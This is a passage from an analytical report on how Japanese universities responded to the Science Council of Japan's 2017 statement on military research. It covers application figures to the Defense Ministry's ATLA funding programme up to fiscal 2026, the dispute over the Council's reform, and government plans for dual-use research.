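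Kajita wrote that other countries were investing strategically in AI, quantum technology, the life sciences, space and the oceans. He argued that Japan should work on them too, for human well-being and its own competitiveness, while keeping a balance with other research. He added that such technologies always have a variety of possible uses, good and bad.

An SCJ text on research integrity, made available by the Cabinet Office (2023), argues that basic and applied research are hard to separate in advanced fields, and that even basic research may lend itself to uses the researcher never intended. It is therefore no longer easy to assess and regulate a technology in advance by its potential for conversion to other uses. The text concludes that researchers and their institutions should manage the technology from a broader point of view.

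The 2017 committee had also found civilian and military research hard to separate, but concluded that scientists should be more careful at the start. The later text presents sorting technologies beforehand as less reliable. It weakens the case for stopping a project merely because a military might use the results, but it gives no reason to disregard the project's aim or funder.

The letter also did not formally replace the 2017 statement. Onishi had told the General Assembly in 2015 that the SCJ's earlier positions stand until it adopts a different one and explains why. Kajita wrote the letter to answer a minister's questions, and the Assembly's agenda for 10 August 2022 included research integrity as a report. After 2022 a university would have found it harder to cite the SCJ to justify rejecting an AI project solely because of its possible military uses, though it could still cite the SCJ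 to justify turning down ATLA's money.

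## How universities responded, 2017 to 2026

In February and March 2018, the SCJ asked 183 institutions what they had done about its 2017 statement. These were the 150 that received the most money in civilian research grants, plus every other national university and national research institute. About 70% of the 135 that replied had taken some action, even if they had only reported the statement to their board or passed it on to departments.

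Far fewer had set up the review that the SCJ wanted. Before the statement, 13.3% already had one. Another 12.6% (17 institutions) had created one because of the statement, 32.6% were considering one, and 40.7% were not. In its 2020 report, the SCJ combined the institutions that had created a review because of the statement with those considering one, and concluded that the statement had an important effect on nearly half. That conclusion is generous, since three-quarters of those considering a review had no date in view for a decision.

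About half of the institutions with no plans for a review thought they were very unlikely to do such research, and ten had nothing to review because they refused all of it.

The statement had a clearer effect on policy towards ATLA. By early 2018, 46 institutions had a policy or procedure for applications to the ATLA programme, and half of these had adopted it because of the statement. Thirty had allowed at least one application.

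### What the rules forbid

Fifty-five institutions gave the SCJ information about their rules. The older documents are mostly charters that mention peace in general terms. Nearly all the rules specifically about military research date from 2015 or later.

Most institutions that used the word "military" in their rules banned the research. Some banned only the development of weapons or defence equipment, and some made an exception for clearly humanitarian work. Institutions that used the SCJ's term, "military security research", were divided between banning it and reviewing it, as were those that wrote about dual-use technology.

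Eleven institutions named the ATLA programme in their rules, and all 11 declined, or came close to declining, to apply. They are probably not typical, because a university that is willing to apply has little reason to name the programme in a rule. Institutions differed more on other military money, such as grants from the American armed forces or contracts with defence companies. Some refused it and others reviewed each case.

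At some universities, a committee representing the whole institution carries out the review, usually an existing committee on research ethics or outside funding. At others, the executives or office in charge of research decide, and they may also be responsible for bringing in research money. Nearly all reviews take place only before a project starts.

Reviewers ask whether a project has a proper purpose and suits the university's mission. They also ask whether it is basic research with civilian uses, whether the researchers control it, how it would affect teaching, and whether both the project and its results will be public. Several institutions borrowed a definition of basic research from the US Defense Department, whose budget category 6.1 covers work aimed at scientific discovery or new inventions. The definition can show that research is far from becoming a weapon, but it is an odd test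 for these reviews because the Pentagon uses the category for research it funds.

ATLA's projects could meet most of these criteria because of its rules on basic research and publication. A university that reviewed applications would therefore often have had grounds to approve them, and an outright ban was the firmest obstacle.

Some institutions asked the SCJ for a standard model or clear criteria, and one worried that friction would arise between universities if each set its own rules. The SCJ left the details to each university as a matter of self-government and denied that it had simply passed the problem on to them.

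### Hokkaido, Shinshu and Nagoya

The SCJ promised anonymity to the institutions in its survey, but some universities made their decisions public. In 2018 Hokkaido University withdrew from a project on using bubbles to reduce the drag of water on ships, which ATLA had funded since fiscal 2016. The university said it withdrew out of respect for the SCJ's statement.

Shinshu University, in Nagano, barred applications because the results might be converted to military use. It reversed this policy in November 2025 and won three awards the following October, one of them for storing hydrogen and methane at normal pressure. *Universities and Military Research* (2026), an editorial in the local newspaper, the *Shinano Mainichi Shimbun*, reports that the university called its internal review strict but did not make the procedure clear. It also accuses the executives of hurrying the change through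 without listening to the staff and students who opposed it.

Nagoya University allowed applications in 2026 but controlled them closely. According to its notice on the fiscal 2026 call (2026), anyone wanting to take part, even as a junior partner in another institution's project, had to contact the university's research safety office about three weeks ahead. Applicants also needed a letter of consent from the head of the corporation that runs the university.

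Nagoya then won its first award, for work on next-generation communications, and opponents held a protest meeting in the city. According to *Japanese Citizens' Groups Rally against Military Use of University Research* (CCTV News, 2026), emeritus professor Junosuke Yasukawa told the meeting that Nagoya's Peace Charter did not address the university's part in the war, and that this weak self-examination helps explain why Nagoya ended up taking the money.

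### The fall in applications

ATLA counts an application as a university's if the lead researcher works at one. The figures up to 2025 come from ATLA's 2026 briefing.

| Fiscal year | University applications | All applications | Universities' share | Awards led by universities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 58 | 109 | 53% | 4 |
| 2016 | 23 | 44 | 52% | 5 |
| 2017 | 22 | 104 | 21% | 0 |
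| 2018 | 12 | 73 | 16% | 3 |
| 2019 | 9 | 101 | 9% | 3 |
| 2020 | 9 | 120 | 8% | 2 |
| 2021 | 12 | 91 | 13% | 5 |
| 2022 | 11 | 102 | 11% | 1 |
| 2023 | 23 | 119 | 19% | 5 |
| 2024 | 44 | 203 | 22% | 8 |
| 2025 | 123 | 340 | 36% | 20 |
| 2026 | 291 | 560 | 52% | 30 |

These numbers understate how much universities participate, because their researchers can also join projects led by a company or a public institute. ATLA allows these partner institutions to remain unnamed.

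The SCJ suggests in a footnote to its 2020 report that the 2017 statement may have reduced applications from universities. But the largest drop, from 58 to 23, came in 2016, before the statement. Applications from public institutes also halved that year, and those from companies fell by about two-thirds, so the cause was probably something that affected all applicants. The low chance of success may have discouraged them, since ATLA had funded only nine of the 109 proposals in the first year.

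The figures for 2017 are better evidence that the SCJ's statement had an effect. The programme's budget grew about eighteenfold. Applications from companies rose from 10 to 55 and those from public institutes from 11 to 27, but those from universities fell from 23 to 22. If university applications had grown as fast as those from public institutes, there would have been about 56. The statement therefore seems to have mattered mainly by discouraging additional university applications as the programme expanded.

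Other factors besides the SCJ's 2017 statement also kept universities out of the ATLA program. Universities had begun writing restrictive policies in 2015 and 2016, while the SCJ was still debating. None of the 22 university proposals won in 2017, which may have discouraged people from applying in 2018. Still, the statement changed some decisions directly, as shown by Hokkaido University's withdrawal and the 23 institutions that credited the statement for their policies on ATLA applications.

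### The awards of October 2026

On 20 October the Defense Ministry announced that it had chosen 47 projects for its fiscal 2026 awards from 560 applications, the most since the programme began. Universities lead 30 of the projects, public institutes 11 and companies six, according to a Kyodo report relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *Applications Surge for Japan's "Military Research" Funding* (2026). Eleven universities won for the first time, including Osaka, Keio, Nagoya and Shinshu.

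Osaka is working on materials for 3D printing and models of aircraft turbine blades, and Gifu University is developing light carbon-fibre composites for drones. Akita University is studying protective coatings for aircraft engines and satellites.

The defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, welcomed the result on X and said that universities' attitude towards defence had clearly changed, J-CAST News reported in *Koizumi Welcomes Surge in University Applications* (2026). The figures partly support him. Universities made five times as many applications as in 2015, the first year, but their share of the total only returned to its level that year. An application also shows what one research team wants and its employer will permit, which may differ from what most scholars at the university think.

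### Why applications rose

Critics of the programme usually begin with university funding. National universities became corporations in 2004, and their state operating grants have since fallen by more than 10%, according to China News Service in *Coercing and Enticing Universities into Military Research* (2026). It also cites an *Asahi Shimbun* estimate that the weak yen and more expensive research materials have at least halved the real value of state funding over ten years.

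Lack of money does not explain why applications rose when they did, though it does explain why a scientist would want ATLA's funding. Universities were already short of money in 2019, when they made nine applications. Applications from companies, which do not depend on university funding, also nearly doubled between 2023 and 2025.

ATLA's changes fit the timing better. It nearly doubled the number of awards in 2025 and introduced grants on easier terms than its contracts. In 2026 it added medicine, which became the largest field, with 11 of the 47 awards. Of the 47, 14 were grants and 33 were contracts.

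A ministry official credited the rise to efforts to promote the programme. In *Research for Both Military and Civilian Use* (2026), the Communist Party's newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata*, blames persistent government lobbying of universities. Both are probably describing much the same activity. Neither the new grants nor the medical theme can explain why university applications doubled in 2023 and nearly doubled again in 2024.

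That earlier rise followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and the Japanese government's new defence strategy that December. Times Higher Education's *Japanese universities ‘cautiously commit’ to defence research* (2026) gives geopolitical instability and financial pressure as reasons the old anti-war stance is softening. This is plausible, but the SCJ's president also sent his letter on dual-use technology in July 2022, and the annual totals do not show its effect separately from the war's.

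New government policy in 2026 probably came too late to have much effect on that year's applications to ATLA's call. On 27 March the Cabinet adopted a science and technology plan that treats science as an indispensable basis for national security goals, according to *Akahata*'s May editorial, *The Defense Ministry's Research Programme* (2026). By then the call had been open for two weeks, and Nagoya University wanted complete proposals from its staff by 24 April.

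The rise was probably so fast in large part because universities lifted their own bans. A ban can hold back every interested researcher on a campus until it ends. Shinshu went from permitting no applications to receiving three awards within a year. According to *Akahata*, 40 national universities, about half of the total, have now applied at some point. If other universities changed their rules as Shinshu did, slowly changing opinion and a long shortage of money could produce a sudden jump.

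### The dispute over the SCJ

The *Shinano Mainichi* argues that the 2017 statement led the government and the ruling Liberal Democratic Party to pressure the SCJ openly, and that this pressure weakened resistance in the universities.

Under the old law, the SCJ nominated its new members and the prime minister appointed them. In 1983 the government assured parliament that the appointment would be a formality. But in October 2020 Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga appointed only 99 of the 105 nominees. The six he refused were all scholars in the humanities and social sciences, and several had publicly opposed government security bills.

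Suga denied that he had refused the six because of their opinions. He said he had taken a broad view of the membership, and complained that it drew too heavily on certain universities and had too few young scholars or members from private universities. This does not explain the refusals well, since three of the six taught at private universities. Suga never gave reasons for the individual cases.

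Nobody has shown that the 2017 statement caused the refusals. But politicians in the ruling party soon attacked it, and that November the science minister, Shinji Inoue, asked the SCJ's president to consider dual-use research. In December a party team proposed separating the SCJ from the state. The government dropped its first reform bill in 2023 after the SCJ objected. Parliament passed a different law on 11 June 2025, and the SCJ became a corporation on 1 October 2026.

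The new body has up to 250 members. Its General Assembly chooses them without the prime minister's involvement, and a panel of outsiders advises on the selection. The state can still subsidise the body. The prime minister appoints its auditors and a Cabinet Office committee that comments on the SCJ's self-assessments.

The government argues that an academy free to criticize the state should not be part of it, and that academies in other rich democracies are mostly separate from government. It also points out that no prime minister can now veto a nominee. In its view, public money justifies some outside scrutiny.

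Critics, including the SCJ's own General Assembly, object that the auditors and the committee let the government supervise the SCJ continuously, whereas before it could interfere only when members were due for appointment. They also distrust the special procedure for choosing the first members, which gave outsiders a say. Manabu Sakai, the minister in charge, added to their fears in May 2025 when he told parliament that the law would allow the dismissal of members who kept making ideological or partisan claims.

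The government is right that the law removes the power Suga used. Critics worry that members who expect government appointees to examine their work may avoid issuing another statement like that of 2017. This fear is reasonable, but the new SCJ has not existed long enough to show whether it is justified.

Pressure on the SCJ is a weaker explanation for the applications. University applications hardly changed after the refusals of 2020, with 12 in 2021 and 11 in 2022. According to ATLA's notice *Applications in Fiscal 2025* (2025), the 2025 call closed on 21 May, three weeks before parliament passed the law. The 2026 call closed more than four months before the SCJ changed its legal form. The long dispute may have made universities less willing to rely on the SCJ, but the change of legal form cannot have caused the record.

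### Government plans for defence research

The ATLA programme is now one of several ways university research can reach the Defense Ministry. The government also identifies civilian ministries' projects that match defence needs. The Cabinet Secretariat's list for fiscal 2026, *Efforts to Strengthen the Overall Defence System*, includes 90 projects in energy, sensing and computing alone. Their combined budget is about 130 billion yen, ten times the ATLA programme's.

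The civilian ministries still run these projects, but they discuss the results with the Defense Ministry, which looks for work to develop further. A university that checks only for military funders would miss all of these projects.

The government also wants new places for such research. The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Japan’s strategy draft urges creation of hubs of industry, government, academia* (2026) describes plans for dual-use centres at state institutes such as Riken by fiscal 2030, covering AI, quantum computing and semiconductors. The draft also mentions defence research sites outside university campuses, with stronger protection against leaks. National universities would receive substantially larger operating grants. If a shortage of money is the main reason for applying to ATLA, that increase should eventually reduce applications.

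A more direct scheme may follow. On 26 November 2026, *Akahata* reported in *Weapons Research Commissioned to Universities* that the Defense Ministry plans to commission research on specific defence problems from fiscal 2027. Universities would do the basic work, and companies would then develop the technology until it could be used in weapons. The ministry would also set up defence research institutes inside universities, closed to anyone without a security clearance. The ministry's model is the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, which did basic research for the radar antennas on Aegis warships.

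*Akahata* opposes the plan, but it quotes ATLA's description of the scheme and prints part of a government document about it. The *Yomiuri* partly supports *Akahata*'s report but places the research sites off campus. The location matters because a closed institute inside a university would restrict access to the campus.

The scheme is not yet settled. The Defense Ministry's *Overview of the Fiscal 2027 Budget Request* (2026) says that the ministry intends to lead research on the most advanced dual-use technology. It does not give amounts for projects that depend on the revision of Japan's security strategy, which will be set when the government draws up the budget.

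If the scheme goes ahead as *Akahata* describes it, universities will find it harder to approve than an ATLA project under their existing rules. The ministry would set the research problem with a military use in mind, and a closed institute would conflict with rules that require openness.
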